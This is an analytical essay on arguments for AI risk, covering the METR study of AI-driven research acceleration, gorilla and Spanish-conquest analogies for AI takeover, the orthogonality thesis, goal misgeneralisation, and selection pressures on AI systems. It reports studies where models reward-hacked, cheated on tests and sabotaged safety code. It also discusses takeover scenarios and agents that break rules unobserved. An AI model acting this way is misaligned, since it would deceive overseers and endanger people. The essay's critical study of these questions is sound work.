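Until recently, almost nobody outside the laboratories could check how much AI was contributing to AI research. In November 2026 METR published a study of this at Anthropic, after eleven weeks with access to staff and internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Noahpinion's *Does it really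 matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI itself was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent.

Anthropic employees using the company's strongest internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Putting 12 and 1.9 into the formula above implies that AI had sped up only about half of the work that determines progress. The comparison is rough, because the employees had used that model for only part of the year and people are poor judges of their own productivity. METR (2026) had made the second point in May, when it found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way the questions were framed. Still, the gap between the two figures is what we would expect from Thorstad's bottlenecks.

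METR reported no sign of bottlenecks serious enough to prevent further progress, but outsiders cannot check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks. He also notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, instead of a lasting increase in speed, so the case for a lasting increase rests heavily on models that outsiders cannot test.

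Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He feared that the details would show other companies how to go faster. He also reported METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Experts cited by Noahpinion draw very different conclusions from this. The technologist Ramez Naam points to OpenAI data in which AI automates only short stretches of research, and Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has required more resources than the last. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, because researchers can check many of its results and let AI practise on them. He expects AI to go from mediocre to superhuman at AI research as suddenly as it did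 at mathematics.

Anthropic has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which it will meet when AI plausibly makes progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The company has said it may meet this threshold imminently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with the company that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

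Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this study, observes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds is still unclear, because a laboratory that goes from no useful AI assistants to good ones will speed up once, whichever row of the table it is in. To tell the rows apart, researchers would need to measure several successive doublings and find that each took less time than the one before, which they have not yet done. Thorstad's objections therefore remain serious, although evidence that AI is speeding up research at a leading laboratory makes the hypothesis less extraordinary than it was in 2024.

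AI could surpass human ability even without an intelligence explosion. Noahpinion argues that if progress continues at its present rate, AI will become superhuman in most domains within a fairly small number of years. This does not settle whether a gradual arrival would be safer.

### From chimpanzee to human

Long before anyone had data on automated research, the main argument for a rapid rise came from human evolution. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated some six or seven million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, only about three times as many as a chimpanzee's 28 billion. Yet humans have walked on the moon, while chimpanzees use simple tools such as sticks to fish for termites. In *Intelligence Explosion Economics* (2013), Yudkowsky took this history as evidence that improvements to our ancestors' brains did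 not bring steeply diminishing returns, so improvements to AI might not either.

The comparison proves that there is no barrier to intelligence just above the chimpanzee's level, and that fairly modest changes to a brain can eventually have enormous practical effects. It is much weaker evidence about how quickly AI will improve. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology. Once that ability became an advantage for our ancestors, evolution could improve it quickly because the easy improvements had not yet been made. AI developers have been trying to make their systems useful all along, so they are less likely to have left such easy gains untouched.

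"Eventually" also covers a very long time. Human brains reached roughly their present size well over 100,000 years before anyone planted a crop. Much of the difference between a human and a chimpanzee today comes from culture, the knowledge that each generation inherits and adds to. Language models already learn from this knowledge, so they can't gain the same advantage again. They might gain a similar one if millions of copies pooled what they learned.

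AI development now provides a more direct test as well. Developers have increased the computing power behind their models far more than threefold, and Epoch's index has mostly climbed steadily. This doesn't rule out a sudden leap later, but it means that tripling the size of a system has no fixed effect. Any example in which the observer is the success story also calls for caution, because only a species that had already made such a leap could ask how easy it was.

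### Gorillas

The usual argument that ability brings power also starts with apes. In a 2015 radio interview, which Notes from the Circus quotes, Bostrom attributed our power over other animals to our intelligence and said that machines that exceeded it "could be very powerful relative to us". Russell's "Gorilla Problem", from his book *Human Compatible* (2019), is whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. In the terms of the previous section, the analogy is as follows.

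| | Humans and gorillas (source) | Advanced AI and humans (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Humans plan, learn and invent far better than gorillas | AI would plan, learn and invent far better than humans |
| Negative analogy | Humans gained power through culture and numbers, over millennia | AI would start with human culture, and its owners could copy it quickly |
| | Gorillas did not build humans | Humans build AI |
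| | Gorillas cannot inspect or train humans | Developers can inspect, test and retrain AI |
| | Humans never needed gorillas | AI needs people to run its power stations and chip factories, at least at first |
| Feature to carry over | The fate of gorillas depends on human decisions | The fate of humans would depend on what AI does |

Greater intelligence is supposed to lead to power because a more intelligent agent finds better means to its ends, and so prevails when its ends conflict with someone else's. But an unarmed person alone in a forest would lose a fight with a gorilla, and for most of our history people with modern brains did not decide the fate of gorillas as a species. Humans gained that power only after large populations had accumulated tools, weapons and institutions over many generations. Intelligence made this possible, but someone comparing human and gorilla brains 100,000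 years ago would have had little idea when it would happen.

This difference could both help and hinder an AI. A new system would not have to invent writing or metallurgy, and a company with enough computers could run a million copies of it. But people own almost everything the system would need to act, whereas gorillas never owned the tools and institutions that humans used against them. The system would have to acquire what it needs from owners who can anticipate the attempt, or persuade them to hand it over.

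The most important difference is that humans build and train AI, which gives us a chance to choose its goals. Russell remarks that the ancestors of gorillas also produced the human line, but by accident, and gorillas had no say in our design. How much our advantage helps depends on how well training works, which the next section discusses. Inspection helps only if it can detect a problem in a system that may be cleverer than its inspectors. Developers still understand the weights poorly, though they are better placed than gorillas, which understand nothing about human brains.

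People have never had a common plan to disempower gorillas. Farmers, loggers and miners pursued their own business in the same forests, and together they caused gorillas to lose control of their future. Carlsmith likewise imagines that many separate acts of power-seeking might add up to humans losing control of theirs. Yet the number of mountain gorillas has grown since the 1980s because people decided to protect them. The analogy is about a weaker species coming to depend on a stronger one, and whether that dependence is fatal depends on the stronger one's aims.

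*Notes from the Circus* objects that the gorilla analogy gives listeners a picture of helplessness without identifying the capacities that would make us helpless. This seems right, because an advocate has to say what the AI could do and how that would give it power over people who resist. Once an advocate has explained this, the gorilla analogy adds little, as Norton would expect.

### The Spanish conquests

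Unlike gorillas, the Aztecs and Incas could organise against those who threatened them, but small Spanish forces still brought down their empires. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in August 1521. In November 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca, in the middle of his own much larger army. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo treated these episodes as precedents for an AI takeover.

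The Spaniards had steel weapons, horses, guns and ships, but they also had a great deal of help. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs fought beside Cortés, and smallpox swept through Tenochtitlan before the final siege. Pizarro arrived just after a civil war over the Inca succession, which had followed an epidemic that was probably also smallpox. Even so, an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572.

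In the analogy with the Spanish conquests, AI resembles a small group with better technology facing a much larger society, and the conclusion is that AI would win as the Spaniards did. The largest difference is that the Spaniards were no more intelligent than their opponents. The conquests are therefore evidence about technology, disease and alliances, and they support the claim about intelligence only if AI would use its intelligence to gain equivalent advantages.

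An AI system could conceivably invent weapons, spread disease, or recruit human allies with money, persuasion or a common enemy. Many of those allies might not know they were helping an AI. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. Pinker (2026) opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* with this passage as an example of the forecasts he finds hard to believe. The Spaniards did not have to design or even understand smallpox, but an AI would have to make a pathogen, probably with the help of human suppliers and laboratories, and people would have a chance to notice at each step.

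Kokotajlo's third example depends less on luck. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz between 1510 and 1515 without an epidemic to weaken his opponents. But he captured ports and trade routes, and left the interior of India to its rulers.

We also remember these campaigns because they succeeded. The Spaniards brought the same advantages to southern Chile, but the Mapuche learned to fight on horseback, drove them out of most Spanish towns there, and in 1641 obtained a treaty recognising a frontier at the Biobío river. The Mapuche had time to study their enemy, and people have had decades to think about dangerous AI, though whether they use that time well is up to them. Unlike the Spaniards, an AI system would also begin its campaign on computers that its opponents house and can unplug.

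The conquests prove that greater numbers and home territory do not guarantee safety against a small, better-equipped opponent, but we can't infer from them how often such an opponent wins.

### The version that survives

AI systems could gain more power than people are able to take back if they far outperform people at activities such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion and strategy, run in large numbers with access to money and equipment, and act against human interests. This premise does not require a single scale of intelligence or an intelligence explosion. It is also narrower than the claim that more intelligent beings always rule less intelligent ones, which is false because people with modern brains spent most of their history without ruling much.

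On current trends, AI will quite likely meet the performance condition eventually, though the date is uncertain. Access is harder to forecast, because it depends partly on what people choose to give away. In the post reported by Common Dreams, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, warned against a "handover" of society to AI. A company that lets AI run its finances, or an army that lets AI choose targets, gives it power without any conflict. The analogies with gorillas and Aztecs offer little guidance here, because neither group took on its conquerors to do useful work.

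The condition that the systems act against human interests concerns their aims, so evidence about their ability cannot establish it. Good forecasts of ability do make it more urgent to find out whether it holds.

An AI that had gained control over humanity might still depend on people to run its power stations, and if it killed them all, it would soon stop working. *AI 2027* accounts for this by having its AI cover the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels in the months before it releases the weapons.

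## Whether training produces the wrong goals

A system capable of taking control of the world might not want to. Developers intend to build helpful systems, and some philosophers expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out what is right and do it. People who fear AI therefore have to explain why its goals would be bad. They usually begin by arguing that intelligence alone would not make those goals good.

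### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that even a very intelligent agent could have almost any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He imagined an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Greater intelligence would help it count faster but would not give it a reason to stop.

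Bostrom allowed a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent one that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also distinguished intelligence from rationality in a fuller sense, using an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but Bostrom's argument requires only that such a man could still be an excellent planner.

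This is a claim about possibility. Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a particular goal would not necessarily be easy in practice. The thesis also does not address how likely bad goals are. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for using the name for three different claims: that bad goals are possible, that they are fairly likely, and that intelligence and goals are almost unrelated, so that good goals would be a fluke. It argues that the papers by Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong that popularized the idea support only the first.

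A factory can paint a car of any power in any colour, but how common each colour is depends on what buyers order. Similarly, the likely goals of AI systems depend on what developers want and how well their methods work. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* suggests that software engineers' strong desire not to wipe out the world could outweigh even great theoretical difficulties. In 2012, Bostrom thought that a goal like counting sand would be easier to build than a human-like set of values. That was reasonable if programmers had to write the goal down, but it is much less obvious for a system trained on human writing, which contains a great deal about what people care about and very little about counting sand.

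### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a more basic objection. They reduce the argument to two premises: the orthogonality thesis, and the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They accept both premises but think the conclusion doesn't follow, because "intelligence" means something different in each. They argue that a machine would need general intelligence of the human kind to escape human control, and that this includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. But they find the orthogonality thesis plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal.

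Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. Those who worry about AI suppose that such a program could realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. To have any of these thoughts, it must consider things beyond the Go board. Müller and Cannon ask why it would not then also think that some things are more important than winning at Go.

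Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could have that thought but would probably not act on it. Suppose an AI whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible considers whether to care about ecosystems instead. It can only judge the two goals by its present one, so it would choose whichever leads to more paperclips, and that is usually the goal it already has. One exception is that a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless it switched, and offer to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ of them if it did. It would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

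Instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, which answers the charge of ambiguity. Means-end reasoning about a wide enough world can lead to bribery, self-protection and even a change of goal. But this answer assumes that the machine has a single, stable final goal. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why the AI could not simply see that ecosystems matter more, Häggström replied that an AI that changed its mind in this way would never have had the paperclip goal in the first place. Häggström now admits that his reply is somewhat circular. People revise their deepest aims fairly often, and an AI with a similarly loose collection of aims might do so too.

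Another possibility is that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence could discover them, and that anyone who knows them must be moved to act on them. Häggström doubts that all three are true but thinks we should give this some probability, which would lower the estimated risk without removing it. Even if all three were true, humans might not survive. For example, if total pleasure is all that matters morally, a moral machine might replace us with something that feels more of it.

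In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung argues that the supposed link between moral judgement and motivation offers no protection. Philosophers who believe in a strict link would say that a person who calls killing wrong but feels no reluctance to kill is not making a sincere moral judgement, though they do not deny that such people exist. A machine could therefore write excellent ethics papers and still kill everyone, and these philosophers would conclude that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

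*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic on biological grounds. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved because they helped organisms to survive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs, and its intelligence cannot be separated from its values. This may well be true of organisms, but for AI the evidence from narrow tasks is against it. Dung points out that developers can train a network to become excellent at maximising almost any reward, including a pointless one. In 2016 OpenAI rewarded a program for its score in a boat-racing game, and the program learned to circle a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets, instead of finishing the race. Dung leaves open whether almost any goal could also produce the very broad abilities of a superintelligence, because perhaps only some goals lead a system to learn so much.

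### Whether trained systems have goals at all

All this talk of goals may suggest a more single-minded machine than developers are likely to build. The strictest kind of goal-directed system is a utility maximiser. It assigns a number, its utility, to every possible outcome, and always takes the action with the highest

expected utility = sum, over all outcomes, of (probability of the outcome given the action × utility of the outcome)

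Such a system would take any opportunity, however strange, that raised this figure even slightly. Grace points out that nothing in the physical world can do this, because the calculation is far too large. She calls real systems that push towards some result "pseudo-agents" and places them on a rough spectrum. A thermostat is at one end. A better thermostat might also open and close the windows. Near the other end is a system that upgrades your house, pays for research and builds a mining empire, all to keep your room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

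Grace thinks that many useful systems could be weak pseudo-agents, less like maximisers than people are. A household robot, for example, could run on a huge number of "if this, then do that" rules. It might tidy a house very reliably, but it would not search for new ways to tidy or try to make itself more consistent. Buyers have some reason to prefer such a system. If maximisers tend to cause great damage whenever their goals are slightly wrong, they will also tend to cause small, costly surprises. Employers already often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

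A common reply is that capable systems would turn themselves into maximisers, because inconsistent preferences lead to losses. Someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to bananas and bananas to apples might pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit they started with. Grace doubts that attempts to remove such inconsistencies must succeed. In her example, a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, but its preferences still run in a circle.

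Writing in 2022, she could imagine that most demand would be for systems like the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to achieve anything in the world. Companies have since built agents that work on a task for hours, so that part of her case looks weaker. But a coding agent that finishes a long job and stops is still far from a maximiser. That difference matters most for the starker argument of Yudkowsky and Soares, in which an AI pursues strange aims without limit. Carlsmith's premises require only a system that makes plans, sometimes for the wrong ends.

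### Evolution and contraception

Even if AI systems do have goals, developers choose the training, so one might expect the goals to be the ones they chose. The best-known argument to the contrary uses human evolution:

1. Natural selection favoured genes whose carriers left more surviving offspring.
2. Our ancestors did not come to want offspring above everything else. They came to want things that usually accompanied reproductive success, such as sweet food, sex and status.
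3. For most of human history, people who pursued these things also tended to have children, so the difference had little effect.
4. Contraception then let people have sex without having children, and artificial sweeteners gave them sweetness without the energy that had made it worth seeking. Many people use both, knowing exactly what they do.
5. Gradient descent favours networks that behave as developers want during training. An AI might therefore come to want something that merely accompanied good behaviour, and pursue it once new options separated the two.

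The fifth step shows only that an AI trained to do X need not want X. Yudkowsky and Soares make a much stronger claim. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes them as saying that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however developers train it.

The post *The Evolution Argument Sucks* first objects that evolution isn't a person and has no goals. The argument is easily repaired by comparing reproductive fitness to the error measured in training. But fitness concerns inherited traits, not molecules of DNA. If selection favoured more DNA, organisms would fill their cells with spare copies of their genome, which would be very little burden to them. People do often want to pass on their traits, because they want children and grandchildren who resemble them. The post adds that the drives that distract us from having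 children also helped create industrial civilisation and its population explosion. The human population has grown from probably a few million when farming began to more than eight billion now.

One commenter replies that we can count births, even though nobody can measure whether our distractions were necessary for industry, and that people have far more babies than chance would produce but far fewer than they could. This seems to me the fairest description of the case. A couple who could have ten children and choose to have two care somewhat about reproduction but don't maximise it. An AI that cared about people in roughly this way would sometimes look after us and often do something else.

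### Genomes and brains

A more damaging objection is that the two processes adjust different things. Natural selection acts on a genome, which helps to build a brain that then learns for itself, whereas gradient descent adjusts the connection weights of the network that acts. A human genome has about three billion letters, which fit into less than a gigabyte, while a brain has about 100 trillion connections. Even at one bit per connection, the brain would hold more than 16,000 times as much information. Gradient descent also uses more detailed feedback, because it calculates a correction for every weight after each small batch of examples, whereas one life gives natural selection little information beyond the number of surviving offspring.

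Barnett and colleagues, who founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, compare evolution to training one algorithm that then trains a network. It would be unsurprising if the network's quirks were hard to predict from the first algorithm's objective, but that would be little evidence about a network that developers train directly, on data they can read. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes a similar point about our genes. No genome of reasonable size could ensure that an adult, whatever their environment, cared only about something as abstract as genetic fitness. Evolution's failure to produce such adults is therefore weak evidence about AI training, which can directly adjust the network, the equivalent of the adult brain.

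Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that the evolution analogy also misdescribes the change of environment. People who use contraception grew up in the modern world, and their brains learned from it. In AI terms, they are the product of a new training run rather than a system trained in the ancestral environment and then moved to a modern one.

Pope, and Barnett and colleagues, prefer to compare training to learning within a lifetime instead. The brain's inborn responses to pleasure, pain and approval correspond to the training signal, and a person's adult values correspond to what the AI learns. Barnett and colleagues argue that you do get what you train for, and give the example of a child raised in a culture where everyone regards lending money at interest as immoral. The child will very probably grow up to think so too.

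This is the better comparison, because in both cases the learning process acts on the network that produces the behaviour. But it is less reassuring than it looks, because people can learn to condemn a practice, perhaps even sincerely, and still find a way to do something very similar. Medieval Christians grew up believing that usury was a sin, yet Italian bankers earned interest by hiding it in the exchange rates of bills payable in another currency. A child also starts with an inherited tendency to care what other people think, whereas a network starts with random weights and can acquire such a tendency only from its data.

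Learned values can also differ from the signal that shaped them. The brain rewards sugar, yet many adults value their health and refuse dessert. Most people would refuse to spend their lives attached to a machine that stimulated their brains' reward centres. They value things that regularly accompanied the reward, such as their families and their work, rather than the reward itself. If AI systems learn in the same way, they will come to value whatever regularly accompanied success in training. Much of that will be what the developers intended, but some will not.

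The objections greatly weaken the inference from evolution to *large* and unpredictable errors, but not the claim that errors are possible, which defenders of the argument can fall back on. Another commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* restates the argument without biology, saying that a low error on the training examples does not show how a network achieves it, so we can't confidently predict what the network will do in unfamiliar situations without studying it further. In this version, evolution is just one clear example of selection for one thing producing a desire for another. The post itself accepts this much, and adds that direct evidence about AI has made broad analogies unnecessary.

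### Coins, coloured spheres and arithmetic

That evidence begins with small systems. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 paper by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, describes agents trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels of the video game CoinRun. The player starts on the left, jumps over pits, avoids monsters, and receives a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put it in random places, the agents still handled the pits and monsters skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

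This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a different end. In another of the team's experiments, agents collected keys to open chests and were rewarded only for opening the chests. Keys were scarce in training, so picking up every one made sense. When the researchers supplied twice as many keys as chests, the agents still collected far more keys than they could use.

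The reward in these games was correct, since the researchers wanted the agents to get the coin and rewarded them for it, whereas OpenAI rewarded the wrong thing in the boat-racing program. Because the coin was always at the right, both "get the coin" and "go right" earned full reward. Standard checks would not have revealed the problem. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, explains that developers measure a network's performance on a separate test set because a network can do well on its training data by memorising it. But new test levels made in the same way would also have had the coin on the right, so the agents would have passed.

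*Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, gives further examples. In one, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and trained with an expert partner that visited them in the right order. The agent learned to follow the partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too, even though its observations showed that it was losing points.

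Researchers also found a simple case of a wrong goal in a language model. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten example conversations in which a computer evaluates sums such as *x* + *y* − 3. Each sum had two unknowns, and the computer asked for both values before answering. Gopher then correctly handled sums with one or three unknowns. But when there were none, it often asked a needless question first, such as "What's 6?" It had apparently picked up the aim of asking at least one question as well as getting the sum right.

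These experiments prove that systems trained by gradient descent can learn the wrong goal, so the argument no longer needs the contraception analogy. They provide little evidence of how often this happens, because the researchers were looking for failures and arranged for two goals to coincide perfectly in training. The CoinRun team also found that the error became rarer as they placed the coin at random in more of the training levels. More varied training is therefore a remedy, at least when developers know what to vary. Whether the CoinRun agents had a goal in any strong sense is also debatable, since a collection of reflexes that mostly push to the right would behave in the same way. Such a collection would be one of Grace's weak pseudo-agents.

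Later work on language models found that the effects of training can spread much further than this. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, whereas the original model never did. The hostility did not appear in a comparison run that used the same code but had the users ask for insecure code for a computer security class.

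Researchers at Anthropic saw something similar in November 2025, after letting a model learn to cheat on programming tests of the kind the company uses in real training. The model also began to misbehave elsewhere, and tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12 per cent of trials. When the researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

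These models seem to have learned something about what kind of character would act as the examples did, and not just a narrow habit. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that training can have effects nobody intended, since few people would have predicted that training on bad code would lead to talk of enslaving humans, but it doesn't support their claim that the results will be alien. Barnett and colleagues observe that the bad behaviour Yudkowsky and Soares list as evidence, such as blackmail, cheating and antisemitism, is all recognisably human. The character in Betley's experiment is a stock villain from human fiction. If a few thousand bad examples can bring out a villain, a larger number of good ones may bring out someone decent, and most conversations with today's models suggest that they often do. However, a model that understood its situation could also behave well in training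 for reasons of its own, and its good behaviour would then be poor evidence about its goals.

### How large an error would have to be

Training will almost certainly never reproduce a developer's intentions exactly, but Grace argues that this is not enough for a catastrophe. People's values also differ, and would probably still differ after long reflection. If an AI's values fell within the human range, a future it shaped would be no worse, on average, than one shaped by some other person. Society also manages a wider range of values with incentives, since even very unpleasant people mostly obey the law when it suits them, though this range may be narrower for a very capable AI. The dispute is over how far an AI's values will be from the ones its developers intended, and nobody knows how large a difference is safe.

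Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that a machine's values can differ very little from ours before the outcome is bad. A machine given every human value except our dislike of boredom might fill the universe with repetitions of a single perfect moment. Grace replies that this example shows only the effect of removing an entire value. One could equally call human faces fragile because a face without a nose looks dreadful, but programs that learn from photographs don't leave out noses. She looked at computer-generated portraits and found almost none with a badly misshapen face. A person listing human values from memory might well leave out boredom, but a system that learns them from a huge number of examples is much less likely to.

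Her example works well for a system that imitates, because a program that draws faces produces typical ones. But a system that searches for the best option tends to find the cases where its standards are wrong. In 2015, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune demonstrated this by searching for images that would get the highest possible scores from networks that recognised objects in ordinary photographs very well. They found patterns that looked to people like static or wavy lines, but that the networks identified as lions or guitars with more than 99 per cent confidence.

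Some simple arithmetic shows why searching matters. Suppose that an AI judges options perfectly, except that one in a million is a disaster which it rates above everything else. If it considers *n* randomly chosen options and picks the one it rates highest, then

P(disaster) = 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

With ten options, the chance is about one in 100,000. With a million, it is about 63 per cent, and with ten million it is over 99.99 per cent. The AI's judgement is equally accurate in all three cases, and only the number of options it searches changes. We therefore cannot tell from an error's size alone whether it is safe.

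But an AI that is only slightly wrong about every option will still choose something nearly as good as the best, however long it searches. Grace says she does not know how to describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic, and asks whether anyone expects disaster from an AI that values satisfaction a little too much relative to joy. Her challenge is fair. An advocate should be able to describe the kind of error that gradient descent would plausibly leave behind. They should also explain why a more capable AI would not recognise the result as something nobody wanted, although recognising it would not be enough if the AI did not care.

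How long a system pursues its goal also matters. Grace points out that someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game should not spend the time saving up for better chess lessons. Many tasks people give AI end within hours or days, and a slightly wrong goal on such a task may waste an afternoon. The danger is greater if companies want systems that manage a business or a research programme for years and keep looking for better ways to succeed.

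## Natural selection among AI systems

AI systems differ from one another, companies copy some and abandon others, and the copies compete for customers and computers. If this is natural selection, evolution acts on AI directly, whether or not training a network resembles it. The novelist Samuel Butler predicted in 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. He also thought it reasonable to suppose that they would treat us kindly, since they would depend on us.

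### The conditions for selection

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection. The members of a population must vary, later members must resemble the ones they came from, and some variants must spread faster than others. None of these conditions requires genes. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI will meet all three. Companies adapt models to different tasks, which creates variation. Developers reuse the code, data and designs of old models in new ones, which creates inheritance. Users also adopt some systems more than others.

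The geneticist George Price worked out what follows from such conditions in an equation that doesn't mention biology:

change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with relative fitness + average change from parent to offspring

Fitness here is the rate at which a variant spreads, and relative fitness is that rate divided by the population's average. The first term is positive when variants with more of the trait spread faster. The second term measures how copies differ from their originals, giving more weight to originals that are copied more.

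Suppose half of all AI agents will break a rule when nobody is likely to notice, and the other half never will. If companies make 1.1 copies of each rule-breaker for every copy of a rule-follower, and the copies are exact, rule-breakers will be 52 per cent of the population after one generation and over 99 per cent after fifty. If they make only 0.9 copies instead, rule-breakers will fall to about half a per cent after fifty generations. The equation holds in both cases, so we still have to find out which traits help an AI system spread.

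Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects competition to favour AI systems that break rules. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it. He predicts that as months pass without mistakes, companies will remove human checks to save money, and later give their systems vague goals, bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that are more cautious will lose business to those that do this. Systems built into a company's daily operations will also survive more often, because they are harder to switch off than standalone ones. None of this requires anyone to intend it, or the systems to want to survive.

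Natural selection has also produced vampire bats that feed hungry neighbours and worker ants that never breed, but Hendrycks doubts that the mechanisms behind such cooperation would protect people. Animals that trade favours need partners who can repay them, and we might have little to offer a far more capable AI. Helping relatives can spread when

relatedness × benefit to the relative > cost to the helper

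but AI systems are much more closely related to each other than to us. Groups of cooperators can also outcompete other groups, but a group of AI systems would keep humans in it only if we made it more effective. Hendrycks therefore expects AI systems to cooperate with one another and not with us.

His definition of selfishness makes the argument look stronger than it is. He counts behaviour as selfish if it helps a system's own information to spread, often at the expense of others, and says that this often includes automating a task and leaving a person jobless. By that standard, a combine harvester that replaces farm workers can be selfish. Selection will almost certainly favour selfishness in this sense, because it is nearly the same as fitness. But this does not establish Carlsmith's power-seeking premise, which requires a system that seeks power in ways its designers did not intend.

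Hendrycks describes how developers moved from programs like the chess computer Deep Blue, whose rules people could inspect, to neural networks that work better but are much harder to understand. This history suggests that competition can outweigh safety, but not that competition produces systems that put their own survival first.

### Breeders and dogs

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's three conditions cover every kind of selection, including breeding, but Hendrycks's prediction of selfishness relies on blind selection, in which nobody chooses what reproduces. Dog breeding meets all three conditions, yet people have bred many dogs for obedience and low aggression, and have often killed the ones that attacked humans.

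Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI is domesticated by this standard, because developers decide which systems to build and release. As Boudry and Friederich point out, GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself in the wild.

Most animals inherit their genes from one or two parents, and species usually change in small steps. AI companies, by contrast, borrow ideas from competitors and can redesign a whole system at once, with some idea of what the changes will do. This leaves less room for an unwanted trait to build up gradually. AI generations may also be slow. At one major model a year, the fifty generations in the example above would take fifty years. Hendrycks imagines AI systems redesigning themselves hundreds of times an hour. That would make selection much faster, but it has not happened yet.

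Domestication can work quickly when breeders choose well. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, selecting only for tameness, and within about six generations some of the pups whimpered for human attention. But Boudry and Friederich stress that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Breeders can also get traits they never wanted, as when breeding bulldogs for flat faces gave them breathing problems.

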